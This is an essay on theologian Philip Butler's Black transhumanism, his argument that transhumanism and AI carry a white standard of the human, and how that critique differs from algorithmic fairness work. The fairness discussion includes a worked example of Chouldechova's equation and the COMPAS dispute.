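# Philip Butler on race, whiteness and who shapes AI and transhuman futures

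## Who Philip Butler is and the ideas he starts from

Philip Butler (also known as Philip Reed-Butler) is an American theologian who writes about race, religion and technology. He teaches at Iliff School of Theology in Denver. His central proposal is Black transhumanism, a program for Black people to make and use technology for their own liberation. He also founded Seekr, a chatbot for self-reflection and mental health that he describes as distinctly Black.

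### Training and career

Butler grew up in Germantown, Maryland, and was fascinated by science and technology from an early age, according to Claremont School of Theology's *Interest in Artificial Intelligence Paves Future for CST Alumnus*. He earned a bachelor's degree at Morehouse College in Atlanta and a Master of Divinity at Emory University's Candler School of Theology, then moved to California for a doctorate at Claremont. College sports had interested him in neuroscience, and he began the doctorate intending to study it together with spirituality.

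Butler turned to technology later. In Griese's *An Interview with Dr. Philip Butler*, published by the group AI and Faith in 2022, he recalls arriving early at a cinema and seeing a trailer for a documentary on science fiction. It raised the question of what the world would look like in 80 years. He had no answer, and he wanted a part in that future. Then, during his coursework, a neighborhood watch volunteer shot and killed the teenager Trayvon Martin in Florida in 2012, and Freddie Gray and Sandra Bland both died in 2015 after police had arrested them. Butler felt he could not go on with his research as if it had nothing to do with the people around him. He concluded that if he disliked the reality he lived in, he would have to make another, and technology looked like a way to do that.

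At the end of 2019 Butler was at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, and in early 2020 he began teaching at Iliff School of Theology as an assistant professor. Iliff's *Philip Butler* now lists him as associate professor of "Theology and Black Post-human Artificial Intelligence Systems" and head of its AI Institute. RNS's *Philip Reed-Butler, Black AI and the future of healing* (2026) also describes him as the institute's director as of June 2026. The Iliff page credits him with some technical work as well, including blockchain protocols for a hemp company and presentations on brain-computer interfaces that induce spiritual experience.

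### The main works

Butler first published his argument about enhancement in "Making Enhancement Equitable", a 2018 article in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. Its subtitle describes a racial analysis of the term "human animal" and a case for including Black bodies in human enhancement. In *Black Transhuman Liberation Theology*, published in December 2019, Butler sets out the whole program: why Black people should give up the label "human", how spiritual practice shows up in the brain, and how spirituality and technology might together serve a long revolt against oppression.

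In *The Black Posthuman Transformer*, a short essay published the same month, Butler (2019) argues against the cyborg, the half-machine figure that many theorists use to picture life with technology. He objects that a cyborg is still an assembly of separate parts. He prefers to imagine a being in which machine and organism merge inside the cell, with nanobots for white blood cells.

*Critical Black Futures* (Butler, 2021) collects essays and art by Black scholars and artists. In the introduction, Butler criticizes mainstream pictures of the future for leaving Black people out, making them irrelevant or letting them die off. He asked contributors, among other things, how the world would differ if Blackness were its dominant economic, political and social force. His own chapter is about an invented Black city, Newhampton.

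Butler's 2022 essay in *The Black Scholar* is about "digital spirituality", which the guest editor's introduction in *Black Religions in the Digital Age* describes as a biotechnological code, most visible in the creative ways Black people use digital tools to get through ordinary life. *Thinking of a Master Plan* (2024), in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, proposes that Black communities own and pool their data, and makes part of the argument through a story in which a New Hampton Data Network links Black neighborhoods across the country. *Black Theology × Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, surveys what Black theologians can contribute to debates about AI. Butler's second monograph, *Still Black, Posthuman* (2026), has been forthcoming for some years, and the bookseller Cokesbury lists its publication date as October 28, 2026.

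### Transhumanism, posthumanism and Black liberation theology

Butler draws on three bodies of thought that rarely meet, and he bends each of them.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend their mental, physical and emotional capacities beyond present human limits. In his book, Butler reproduces a formal two-part definition. One part describes an intellectual and cultural movement whose members believe that fundamentally improving the human condition is possible and desirable, especially through technologies that would eliminate aging and greatly enhance people's capacities. They want those technologies to be widely available. The other part describes the study of the promises, dangers and ethics of such technologies.

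When Griese asked him for a brief definition of transhumanism, Butler gave what he called an abbreviated version of one by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long associated with the movement. Butler defined it as "any augmentation of intellectual, psychological and physical capabilities" and added that some people would include spiritual ones. His version changes the meaning of Bostrom's, which is about people who hold a certain belief and want a large change. Butler leaves out the belief, the end of aging and the word "greatly", so by his definition a person can be transhuman without ever having heard of transhumanism.

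Posthumanism is a family of theories that no longer treat European humanism's idea of "the human" as the center and measure of everything. Butler defines it briefly as a de-centering of the human, and adds that the human of the Enlightenment was a white man. Without that figure at the center, people are seen as one kind of animal among others in a larger ecosystem, which is why he associates animal rights and the sustainability movement with posthumanism.

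Transhumanists use "posthuman" for the being they expect enhancement to produce eventually, perhaps a mind uploaded to a computer or a body with new genes and implants. In a footnote to the Georgetown essay, Butler distinguishes this technological posthuman from a person who has changed only in outlook, someone who no longer identifies as human or no longer sees humans as the center of the universe. This change in outlook is the basis of his Black posthumanism, the position that Black people should define themselves outside the category of the human because Europeans built that category to exclude them.

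Black liberation theology is a school of Christian thought that judges religious claims by whether they serve the freedom of Black people. It took shape in the United States in the late 1960s, above all in the work of James Cone. Theologians in this tradition often speak of God's "preferential option", meaning that God takes the side of the oppressed. In Simon's *Heaven in the Here and Now*, a 2024 interview in *Geez* magazine, Butler said that if he had to put on a theological hat, it would probably come from this school. He keeps its standard for judging religious claims but disagrees with it about God and about the word "human", which earlier liberation theologians had claimed for Black people and which he wants to abandon.

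### What counts as technology

The book defines technology very broadly, as "any system that can manifest itself in the natural world". The system may be simple or complex, open or closed. It may copy itself or produce something else, and it may arise without human help.

Butler regards language, the body and rice as technologies. He likens language to a prosthesis that Black Americans partly put on and take off when they code-switch, or change their way of speaking to suit the company. He counts ten biological systems in the body and treats personality, identity and sexuality as features that emerge from them. In his conversation with Griese, he observed that the word "technology" makes people think of a smartphone or teleportation and hardly ever of a cultivated crop like rice, though people have been innovating in this way for centuries.

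His most personal example is his grandmother, who died in 2018. He says her pacemaker helped keep her alive for ten more years. "Without knowing it, she was transhuman", he told Griese, because she had a life-extension device.

Few transhumanists would put it that way. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes a movement that wants to transform the human organism radically, with the aim of becoming posthuman. By this standard, Butler's grandmother simply received good medical treatment, because her pacemaker restored a rhythm that most hearts keep unaided and returned her to the ordinary range of human life. Butler has a fair answer, which is that transhumanists say they want longer life, and the pacemaker gave her ten more years. Anyone who calls that mere medicine has to explain where medicine stops, and bioethicists have argued over that boundary for decades.

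His own account raises a harder problem. If the body is already technology, his grandmother's pacemaker connected one technical system to another rather than bringing technology into her life. Butler accepts this elsewhere. He told Claremont School of Theology that "We're all tech" and called the meshing of people and technology an illusory notion, since it supposes that the two were once separate. But then she was transhuman before the surgery, and so is everyone else. The pacemaker illustrates the idea vividly, but it doesn't mark the point at which a person becomes transhuman.

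Butler seems to define technology so broadly mainly to change how his readers see themselves. If they count farming, speech and the body as technology, they can take his call to build it as a continuation of what they already do, rather than an invitation into a field that belongs to other people in California. In his 2021 review of *Black Transhuman Liberation Theology* for Reading Religion, Jacob Boss describes the book working this way. He says Butler prompts readers to notice the engineering behind common foods and even pets, then asks why they should not take deliberate charge of a biotechnological evolution already under way. The broad definition also corrects histories of invention that count engines and computers but leave out agriculture, including Africa's.

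But this definition is too broad to be useful, since even a thunderstorm is a system that manifests itself in the natural world. "Transhuman" has the same problem. It applies to almost everyone, so it doesn't distinguish a person with reading glasses from a person with an edited genome, and most ethical disputes about enhancement are about differences of that kind.

Butler's wide definition of technology undermines one of his own complaints. He says that Black people mostly consume technology and should start making it, but by his definition anyone who grows rice or coins a phrase already makes it. The complaint only makes sense if "technology" has its everyday meaning, which he slips into in practice. He told Simon, for example, "Most tech is made on a desk or a laptop". He singles out AI because he expects it to be among the most pervasive and influential technologies, and because he sees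 it as a way for Black people to gain political and social power. Those are sensible reasons, and they don't depend on the wide definition.

### Spirituality as habit

Butler treats spirituality much as he treats technology. He first defined it as a person's connection with God or with whatever lies outside the self. He now says, as he told Griese, that "spirituality is anything that you do on a regular basis". He reasons that what people do is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. People act in ways they expect to bring results, so a habit contains a kind of faith. The habit need not involve God or the universe, only a relation to oneself and one's surroundings.

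Under this definition, researchers can observe spirituality. The book reviews brain-imaging studies of spiritual practices, and Butler suggests extending these studies to Black life in general, from cooking to protest. He wants to recognize rioting as a form of spirituality and wonders about its brain chemistry. Reading Religion notes that he is careful to say he is not explaining what causes spiritual experience. He is interested in intention: if people could measure what a practice does to a particular body, they could choose the practices that work for that body, and technology could strengthen those practices.

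The definition does not separate good habits from ruinous ones. Compulsive gambling is also a regular habit, and a scanner would find its traces as readily as those of prayer. Butler's standard comes from liberation theology, since he values practices that sustain people in a struggle for freedom. He says that when deaths keep appearing in the news, people have to mourn and keep working, and an inner discipline helps them do both. Boss, who otherwise admires the book, hopes Butler will respond in future to critics who warn that contemplative practices can themselves harm physical or mental health.

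These ideas rest on a view of the world that leaves little for a God to do. Butler calls himself a physicalist, by which he means, he tells Simon, that what we have is all we've got. He reasons that matter millions of miles away is the same as matter here, so heaven, if there is one, is made of the same stuff, and people should look for it on earth. He also believes that the ancestors are still here in a different form.

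In the book, however, he defends what he calls "vitalistic panpsychic animism", the idea that a single enlivening force runs through everything that exists, and he draws on Bantu and Yoruba thought to support it. Most philosophers would treat vitalism and physicalism as opposed, because vitalists have usually held that life needs something more than matter. Butler could reconcile the two by treating the force as a property of matter. He leans that way in his essay on the transformer, where he connects a vital energy to the movement of subatomic particles, although the connection is closer to metaphor than to physics. His argument about race and technology depends little on whether he can reconcile them.

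By 2024 Butler had gone almost seven years without a church and did not expect to return. His reason is an old one in theology. During his coursework, with the deaths of Black Americans in the news, it seemed not to matter whether God cared, because God was not going to do anything about it. He told Simon he would not want to spend eternity with someone who had declined to intervene. This view removes the preferential option, the promise on which much liberation theology relies. If no help is coming from outside, liberation depends on what people do and make, and technology does some of the work that other theologians leave to providence. Butler still calls his work theology, by which he means asking the questions that believers are afraid to ask. He says people are owed answers from a commitment that demands their lives.

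Butler makes three claims that do not depend on God, so a reader who rejects his religious views, or has no religious views, can still weigh what he says about race and technology.

- **The human.** The "human" whom transhumanists hope to improve is a local figure, white and Western, whom they mistake for everyone.
- **AI.** AI systems carry the same standard. Butler hears it in the cadence of the early Siri and Alexa, and he thinks it goes deeper than the errors that engineers usually call bias.
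- **Who builds.** As long as Black people only use what others make, they will live in what he calls "somebody else's future", and the remedy is to build the technology themselves.

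## Whether transhumanism's idea of the human is white

The first of Butler's three claims is about whom transhumanists have in mind when they talk of improving "the human". He traces their idea of the human to the European Enlightenment, and much of his argument concerns the harm Black people suffered because of that idea, long before anyone proposed mind uploading.

### From the Enlightenment to transhumanism

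In an essay for the Political Theology Network, Butler lists disembodied consciousness, emotional distance, objectivity and autonomy as traits that thinkers have historically given the human. These thinkers presented the traits as universal but, in his account, modelled them on the white man. He calls norms of this kind "protonormativity", which he explains in the Georgetown essay as ideas and ways of life that stem from one prototype, here a white, heterosexual man who is not transgender.

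A prototype also creates a ranking, because people can resemble it more or less closely. Butler compares the human to the chain of being, a medieval ordering of creatures from lowest to highest, and to speciesism, the habit of valuing one's own species above others. Each gives more value to beings nearer the top or the center. Europeans placed Black people far from the prototype, so Black people got little of the protection that being human was supposed to bring.

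Butler told Griese that transhumanism is "an immediate extension of the Enlightenment project", in which progress comes before everything and it doesn't matter who is left behind. He thinks this attitude excuses the racial hierarchy and colonial harm of the past and lets both continue.

Transhumanists would accept part of this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, they claim humanism and the Enlightenment as their true heritage, and some analysts call the movement humanism on steroids. But transhumanists would say they do care who is left behind. They want the technologies to be widely available, and Butler acknowledges that they warn about government eugenics and about genetic engineering that goes wrong. They may fall short of these aims, but to show that, Butler needs evidence of what they do.

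### Four objections

According to Jacob Boss's review, Butler raises four linked objections to transhumanist visions in the 2019 book: that these visions are wrongly universalist, that they imagine a technological utopia will wipe out race and racism, that they have roots in racist science and philosophy, and that they ignore African innovation.

Butler's complaint about universalism is that transhumanists treat race as inconsequential when they discuss bodies. He says they use "race" to mean the whole human race and set aside the histories, cultures and classes that come with racial difference. His example is "human biodiversity", which he presents as the transhumanist term for all bodily variation. The example doesn't fit his complaint well, because the phrase is best known as a label for writers who believe that races differ by nature in intelligence and that race matters a great deal.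 If transhumanists use it, that is better evidence of racist roots than of indifference to race.

Butler observes that the idea of uploading a mind implies that mind and body can be separated, so that a person could leave the body behind or take another. Racism could continue even if this made race seem to disappear, because it also works through inheritance, reputation and ownership. An uploaded person would still have a family history and a bank balance, and somebody would own the servers they ran on.

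Butler finds the racist roots in Immanuel Kant and David Hume. He quotes Kant's statement that Africans have by nature "no feeling that rises above the ridiculous", and says that Kant dismissed what a Black man had said purely because of his skin color. Biopolitical Philosophy's blog post *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) relays a Vice report about Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In the 1990s, Bostrom wrote to a transhumanist email list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologized in January 2023 and repudiated the email. The blog post presents transhumanism as a eugenic worldview bound up with racism. One old email can't establish that, but it shows that the racism Butler finds in the eighteenth century was still present in transhumanist circles two hundred years later.

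Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* illustrates the neglect of Africa. Much of the early history it covers is European, including Icarus, medieval alchemists and Renaissance humanists. Butler answers with Bantu and Yoruba ideas of a life force and his broad definition of technology. This objection is the least damaging of the four, because a transhumanist could add Africa to the history without changing the rest of the program.

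### "Human" as a technology

Butler claims that the human is "deployed as a technology of white supremacy". He means this almost literally, since he counts language as a technology. In the Georgetown essay, he describes the label "human" as a tool that separates those who receive protection from everything else. He adds that nobody is human, "not even white people", although white people benefit from the label.

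In the book, Butler calls the word "human" a prosthesis that Black people can only partly remove, because they are so invested in a society that uses it. He argues that even debating what the word should mean keeps them inside the system. He writes that claiming the word has produced no concrete liberation, and that Black people who insist on their humanity reinforce the hierarchy that ranks them low. He compares them to people feeling their way along a dark tunnel. One way out is to demolish the tunnel, which looks like suicide because the roof may fall in, and he asks what they might build if they survived.

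The claim that the word has achieved nothing is too strong. British abolitionists circulated an image of a kneeling slave with the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" In 1968, striking sanitation workers in Memphis carried signs that read "I AM A MAN", and they won recognition for their union. Historians can argue about how much the slogans helped, but to defend his claim Butler would have to show that they didn't help at all.

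Butler has better support for the weaker claim that being counted as human doesn't keep people safe. Caroline Koegler, writing for the Critical Posthumanism Network in 2021, shows that nineteenth-century racism often worked without denying that Black people were human. She cites the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who thought that what a slave owner really believed was that some human beings are slaves. She also cites the literary scholar Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, who argues that slavery relied more on degrading and criminalizing enslaved people's humanity than on denying it.

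This history supports Butler's account but also complicates it. If Europeans counted Black people as human but ranked them lowest, they did not create the category simply to exclude them. Butler describes the human as both a boundary and a ranking, and the evidence fits the ranking better.

### Césaire, Wynter and Fanon

Butler takes his anti-humanism mainly from Aimé Césaire (1913–2008), a poet and politician from Martinique who helped found Negritude, a movement of Black consciousness among French-speaking writers. In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), Césaire attacked Europe's idea of itself as civilized. In his essay for the Political Theology Network, Butler draws from Césaire a permanent stance of refusal, "never again", which people must keep up even after a colony wins its freedom.

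Butler also takes from Césaire the idea that living things are inseparable from their surroundings. Césaire, borrowing from Aldous Huxley, wrote that a lion is also the antelopes and zebras it eats and the grass they graze on, because it could not exist without them. Butler reasons that if people are entangled with the world in this way, the detached, self-sufficient human that philosophers describe does not exist.

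Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and theorist, argues that Europeans took one version of the human, which she calls "Man", and presented it as the human itself. Butler credits her and Césaire for his claim about the human as a technology. He also borrows her idea that a belief framework can let people create a counter-world.

Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined Algeria's war of independence, ended *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) by calling for a new man. Butler starts his argument from Fanon and agrees that assimilation is a trap, in which Black people try to become white while white people try to become human. But Butler thinks a "new human" repeats the problem, because it leaves Black people working within a European term.

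Butler links this disagreement to politics. Fanon wanted total independence, which Butler thinks left a new nation to decide what a civilized person should be. Césaire supported departmentalization, which made Martinique a department of France in 1946. Butler reads this as infiltration, a way to use French rules to protect Martinican culture and avoid the debt and isolation that France and others had imposed on Haiti.

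Césaire's work does not fit this argument well, however. In the same *Discourse*, he called for "a humanism made to the measure of the world", a line quoted in another essay for the Political Theology Network. Departmentalization was also a demand that France apply its existing category of citizen equally to Martinicans. Wynter's best-known essay has "Towards the Human, After Man" in its title, so she too wants to give up "Man" and keep the human. Butler can point to Césaire's poetry, where the boundaries of the human do dissolve. But Césaire and Wynter, his two authorities, are closer to Fanon than to him on whether to keep the word "human".

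### Black posthumanism and the transformer

Butler told Griese that the introduction to his first book contains nine tenets of Black posthumanism, and that these are the foundation of Black transhumanism. He also stressed that life may be nonlinear and deliberately paradoxical. He contrasted this with how humanism and transhumanism, in his view, both keep order by dividing things in two.

The Georgetown essay emphasizes the local and the complex. Butler starts with particular people in a particular place instead of measuring everyone against an archetypal person. He cites the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant's consent "not to be a single being", and he extends personhood to anything that exists, perhaps including the planet. He says he is concerned with the freedom of "Black people—not humans", because an argument addressed to everyone might not concern Black people at all.

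Butler then calls Black people "transhuman", and himself raises the objection that the word contains "human". He answers that transhumans don't have the limits of humans and are always becoming something else, so the word can serve as a placeholder.

Butler pictures what they might become as the "Black posthuman transformer," which replaces the cyborg that Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" made famous in feminist theory. He notes that Haraway found Black women's existence the most cyborg-like because it was furthest from the norm, and that theorists treat a being as more of a cyborg the further it is from the human, so the human remains the point of reference. He traces the cyborg's separate parts to a European habit of sorting, which he thinks misses how distant parts of a life affect one another.

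The transformer has no such parts. Its skin cells contain graphene, its finger can turn into a machine gun, a sneeze can release tiny drones, and it can change gender. Butler admits that producing it would take a wide social shift as well as loans and venture capital, and he wonders whether anyone would leave Black people alone to do the engineering. He considers even Shuri, the inventor in the film *Black Panther*, only a forerunner of the cyborg, because her technology has not merged with her cells.

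The image makes Butler's point about entanglement vividly, but it is less of an alternative to transhumanism than he suggests. Transhumanists already want radical enhancement, and Butler mainly changes whose freedom it serves. An engineer who tried to build the transformer would also have to distinguish skin from blood, as Butler does in describing it.

Butler also criticizes posthumanism while building on it. In his essay on Césaire for the Political Theology Network, he lists it with transhumanism among the new versions of humanism that bring white supremacy back. He can consistently do both if he keeps the idea that humans are not the center of everything and rejects other posthumanists' neglect of race.

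Other scholars share that complaint. In *Humanist Missteps, A Black Studies Critique of Posthumanist Archaeologies*, Greer (2024) objects that archaeologists have focused on the split between humans and things, which is only one part of humanism. Koegler's essay for the Critical Posthumanism Network recounts a conversation, published in 2016, in which one scholar called plantations "the slavery of plants" and Haraway added microbes. Critics replied that this obscures Black enslavement by including it in a long list of exploited life.

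The same criticism applies to Butler's own view that anything that exists can be a person. If the cotton plant is a person too, he has to explain why enslaving the people who picked cotton was worse than harvesting the plant.

### What defenders of enhancement can answer

The usual reply is that if enhancement is good, the remedy for unfairness is equal access. The bioethicist Keisha Ray makes a version of this case in *How do we talk about enhancement after Ferguson*, written after a white police officer killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Ray asks whether, as a Black woman, she should give up studying enhancement for activism. She decides that studying enhancement is her activism, because enhancement can open opportunities when social reform seems out of reach. Her example is cognitive-enhancing drugs for students whom the school system has failed.

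Ray also writes that enhancement can help people meet the "normative expectations of our world", and Butler would challenge her on this. If those expectations derive from a white prototype, equal access gives everyone an equal chance to get closer to that prototype. A drug may help a student pass an exam without changing the school or the people who decide what earns marks. But the student might well want the drug anyway, and Butler himself argued in his 2018 article for including Black bodies in human enhancement. His objection is strongest when he asks who defines improvement, and it is not a reason to withhold a useful treatment.

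Transhumanists can also say that a movement's origins don't settle whether it is right. Kant's contempt for Africans does not refute what he wrote about human dignity, and opponents of slavery could use the idea of dignity against people who shared his contempt. Butler answers that this history still has effects, because the rights of Black Americans still disappear when they need them. That is a fair answer about the word "human". To apply it to transhumanism, he would have to show that transhumanists today build the old ranking into what they call an improvement, and neither Kant's remarks nor Bostrom's email shows that.

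Some transhumanists have already stopped treating being human as the measure of moral worth. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration*, an international group that included Bostrom drafted the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. The declaration's signatories support the well-being of all sentience, including animals and future artificial minds. James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the World Transhumanist Association, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that rights belong to persons, whether or not they are human. He called the opposite view "human-racism".

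Like Hughes, Butler wants to separate worth from the human. But Hughes's label is an example of what bothers Butler, because it uses the moral force of the word "racism" to defend beings who mostly don't exist yet.

### Gilroy's case for a better humanism

The strongest opposition to Butler comes from Black and anticolonial thinkers who share his view of European humanism but want to replace it with a real humanism. The British scholar Paul Gilroy calls his version "planetary humanism". According to the Political Theology Network essay on him, Gilroy bases it on the pain, disease, humiliation, grief and care for loved ones that people everywhere experience. He thinks solidarity based on race or nation comes too automatically. In his view, Europeans deprived colonized people of their humanity and destroyed the unity of the species, so the remedy is to restore that unity.

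Gilroy asks people to imagine a society in which race would make no sense, as a step toward a fairer one, though he doesn't claim that race no longer matters. He also offers a different history of human rights, which begins with Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and campaigned against it. Starting with Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, makes the idea of human rights look compromised. One of Gilroy's modern examples is Antonis Deligiorgis, a Greek army sergeant who rescued Eritrean and Syrian refugees. Gilroy says Deligiorgis chose to recognize them as human.

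Butler rejects this approach in general terms. In his essay on Césaire, he writes that affirming a people's humanity, even a humanity outside white supremacist molds, falls short of the anti-humanism he wants. He says that destroying humanism requires destroying the human. The Critical Posthumanism Network's *Animality and Blackness* gives him some support. It warns that scholars who read Black thought as a protest against "denied humanity" overlook the other ideas of being that Black people have produced. That is a good reason to read Black writers more widely, but not to think that Douglass was mistaken when he demanded to be treated as a man.

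Gilroy's position has a practical advantage because it gives strangers a reason to help one another. Butler's also has an advantage, because people can act on it without waiting for strangers to help.

### Whether the category is at fault

If nobody is human, Butler needs another basis for saying, as he does in the Georgetown essay, that humanity doesn't protect Black people "in the ways that it should". One candidate is the life force that, in his book, runs through everything without gradation. It would give Black lives a worth that no European has to confirm, but it would give the same worth to everything else. Another is his commitment to liberation, but that only persuades people who already share it.

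The capacity to feel would serve Butler better. He mentions a 2022 British law that recognizes animals as sentient, though he doesn't build a theory on it. A standard based on feeling would explain why the cotton picker matters more than the plant, without requiring the word "human". It would also bring Butler close to Gilroy, who starts from pain and grief. The drawback is that such a standard is universal, so it protects white people on the same terms.

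The main question is whether the category of the human is at fault or people have applied it unequally. If the category were at fault, including Black people in it should leave them no better off, and some other category should serve them better. American history doesn't fit the first prediction, because Black Americans gained freedom and the vote partly by demanding recognition as equal human beings. Police still kill them at a higher rate than they kill white Americans. This history suggests that the category is useful but people apply it unequally.

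A scene in Butler's story casts doubt on the second prediction. Ms. Stone, an elderly Black woman in a future Chicago, shoots a delivery robot. The courier company pursues her for the attempted murder of a humanoid, which normally carries seven to ten years in prison. Personhood now extends beyond humans, as Butler hopes, and a company uses it against a Black woman. She gets only ten days of house arrest because her community has pooled its data and can provide a decent lawyer. Her protection here comes from her neighbors' collective power, which would have worked just as well if everyone involved had still called her human.

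## Whether AI carries whiteness, and how that differs from bias

Butler's second claim applies his argument about the human to AI. In a 2022 lecture, described in Drew Theological School's *Drew Hosts Technology x People* (2022), he said of the supposedly universal standard of the human, "In America, we call this whiteness." He thinks technologists build this standard into their systems. His argument implies that the standard would remain even if the systems made no more mistakes about Black people than about white people.

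### Voice assistants and policing

Butler uses voice assistants as an everyday example. He told Griese that Siri and Alexa began as white women and that their makers later let them take on other personas. In his view, a "standard of whiteness" remained in the cadence of their speech and in "a kind of a standardized way of doing things". Hiring a Black voice actor wouldn't remove it, since the actor could still be reading a script whose pace, manners and idiom followed that standard.

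Butler offers no recordings or measurements to support this. *The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) repeats a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin that gives it some support. When a team at Apple was developing Siri's speech recognition for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, one member asked about African American English. His boss replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." The story also complicates Butler's term, because most speakers of Singaporean and Indian English aren't white, and Apple wanted them as customers. The boss seems to have assumed that Black Americans couldn't pay.

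According to the publisher's summary of *Black Theology × Artificial Intelligence*, Butler considers why Black communities are skeptical of both existing and imagined AI. He then names four areas where Black theologians and religious scholars have already done useful work: white supremacy, surveillance and policing, consciousness, and God.

Mayuri Patankar's review of the volume, AI and Faith's *The Ethics of Everything*, gives more of the argument. Butler describes AI as an extension of state policing that upholds white supremacy digitally through its data, its algorithms and a lack of regulation. He traces this to AI's origins in the United States, where race influenced what engineers designed, which data they collected and which laws governed the results. He argues that this is how scientific racism, the old effort to rank races by measurement, reached present-day systems. He doesn't expect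 God to intervene. He also argues that if AI claims to be conscious, it must first answer for its part in racial oppression. That demand seems better directed at the companies and agencies that choose how to use the software, since they can answer it.

The policing argument is strongest where police use the software. *When the algorithm is wrong* (Macdonald, 2026) describes three Black people whom police accused because of facial recognition errors. Police accused Porcha Woodruff of robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Robert Williams spent 30 hours in custody. Quran Reid went to jail for a theft in a state he had never visited.

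The argument is too broad as a description of AI in general, since a program that translates menus doesn't police anyone. Butler also needs to show how old racism gets into a new system. Arrest records are one plausible route. If police have watched Black neighborhoods more closely than others, a program trained on arrests will partly learn where police patrolled.

### Three related accounts

Cave and Dihal mainly study how people picture AI. They find that robots, chatbots, stock images and film androids are mostly white, in color or in race. They argue this is because white Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with white people, and so gives white features to machines that have these qualities. White robot servants also allow a fantasy of leisure with no people of color in it. Cave and Dihal don't think white designers are simply copying themselves, because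 the same industries have often imagined alien villains as East Asian.

Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects that this case relies on just 39 images and that white plastic evokes race about as much as a white fridge does. The fridge is a poor comparison for a machine with a face. Cave and Dihal cite experiments in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recolored a humanoid robot to match Black and white skin tones, and between 53% and 70% of participants assigned it the matching race. This shows that people can see race in a robot, but not that they see it in ordinary white plastic.

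Yarden Katz, who wrote *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), is more concerned with institutions. He told Roberto Sirvent of Black Agenda Report that AI is a flexible idea that serves projects such as expanding prisons and restructuring labor. He rejects "algorithmic accountability" and "ethical AI" because he thinks they draw attention to the insides of computers and away from the violent institutions that use them. He wants activists to refuse AI.

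Ali (2024) goes further in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, suggesting that AI is itself an adaptation of whiteness and asking whether anyone could decolonize it. Butler shares much of this diagnosis, but he can't accept that AI is white by nature, because he wants Black people to build it. His position requires whiteness to be something that particular people put into AI and others could leave out. Ali's definition of whiteness is still useful to Butler. Ali defines it as both an identity that some people have and a "tacit invisible background standard", and Butler's claim about AI is mostly about the standard.

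### The case for measuring bias

Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure and reduce differences in how automated systems treat groups of people. Their best argument is that this has worked.

Butler mentions *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labeled faces male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program mislabeled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

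The companies released new versions. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. In 2020, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon suspended police use of its software. Williams's lawsuit against Detroit also helped. In 2024, the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone.

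Color Of Change, an American racial justice organization, calls for regular audits, community review boards and strong data protection laws in *Advancing Equity and Reimagining Technology*. It also co-led a boycott of Facebook by more than 1,000 companies, after which Facebook released its final civil rights audit and agreed to appoint a vice president for civil rights. The group writes that its vision "isn't about creating new technology", which sets it somewhat apart from Butler. But a Black applicant whom a bank's software wrongly rejects can get more immediate help from a law against biased lending than from a new theory of the human.

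### What a fairness test asks

Suppose a court uses a program that flags some defendants as likely to be arrested again. Fairness researchers would compare four quantities for each group of defendants:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group whom police will arrest again.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom police do arrest again.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of those future arrestees whom the program flags.
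- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom the program flags by mistake.

The four are linked by an equation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and TPR is 0.6 for both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
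|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| People not arrested again | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 75 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since 80% of flagged people are arrested again. Yet someone who won't be arrested again is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 3.75% without making its flags less reliable would reduce its TPR to 15%, so the program would miss 85% of the people it was meant to find. As long as the base rates differ and the program wrongly flags some people, all three measures cannot be equal across the groups.

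This was the issue in a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that in one Florida county COMPAS had wrongly flagged 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. The company behind COMPAS answered that its scores were equally reliable for both groups. Both sides could be right, because they were using different measures of fairness. The equation shows how each choice affects the error rates, but a court or legislature has to decide which errors matter most.

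### Whether passing the tests would satisfy Butler

Butler's views commit him to saying that even if a system passed every fairness test its users chose, that would not be enough, though he doesn't discuss this exact case.

Fairness tests usually measure whether a system serves its purpose equally well for everyone, but Butler questions the purpose itself. He told Griese that he prefers "precision over prediction", by which he means using data about a particular neighborhood to learn what its people need, instead of using one general dataset to forecast what they will do. For example, a court that predicts missed hearings may jail a defendant who has no car, when it might arrange a ride if it asked what the defendant needed.

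Engineers could make Siri understand every dialect equally well, which would remove the measurable bias in its speech recognition. Siri could still answer everyone in the same standard English, with the same manners, and that is the standard Butler objects to.

Butler also cares about who makes the system. If the designers had already decided what a product was for, even a fair one would belong to "somebody else's future", as he put it to Simon.

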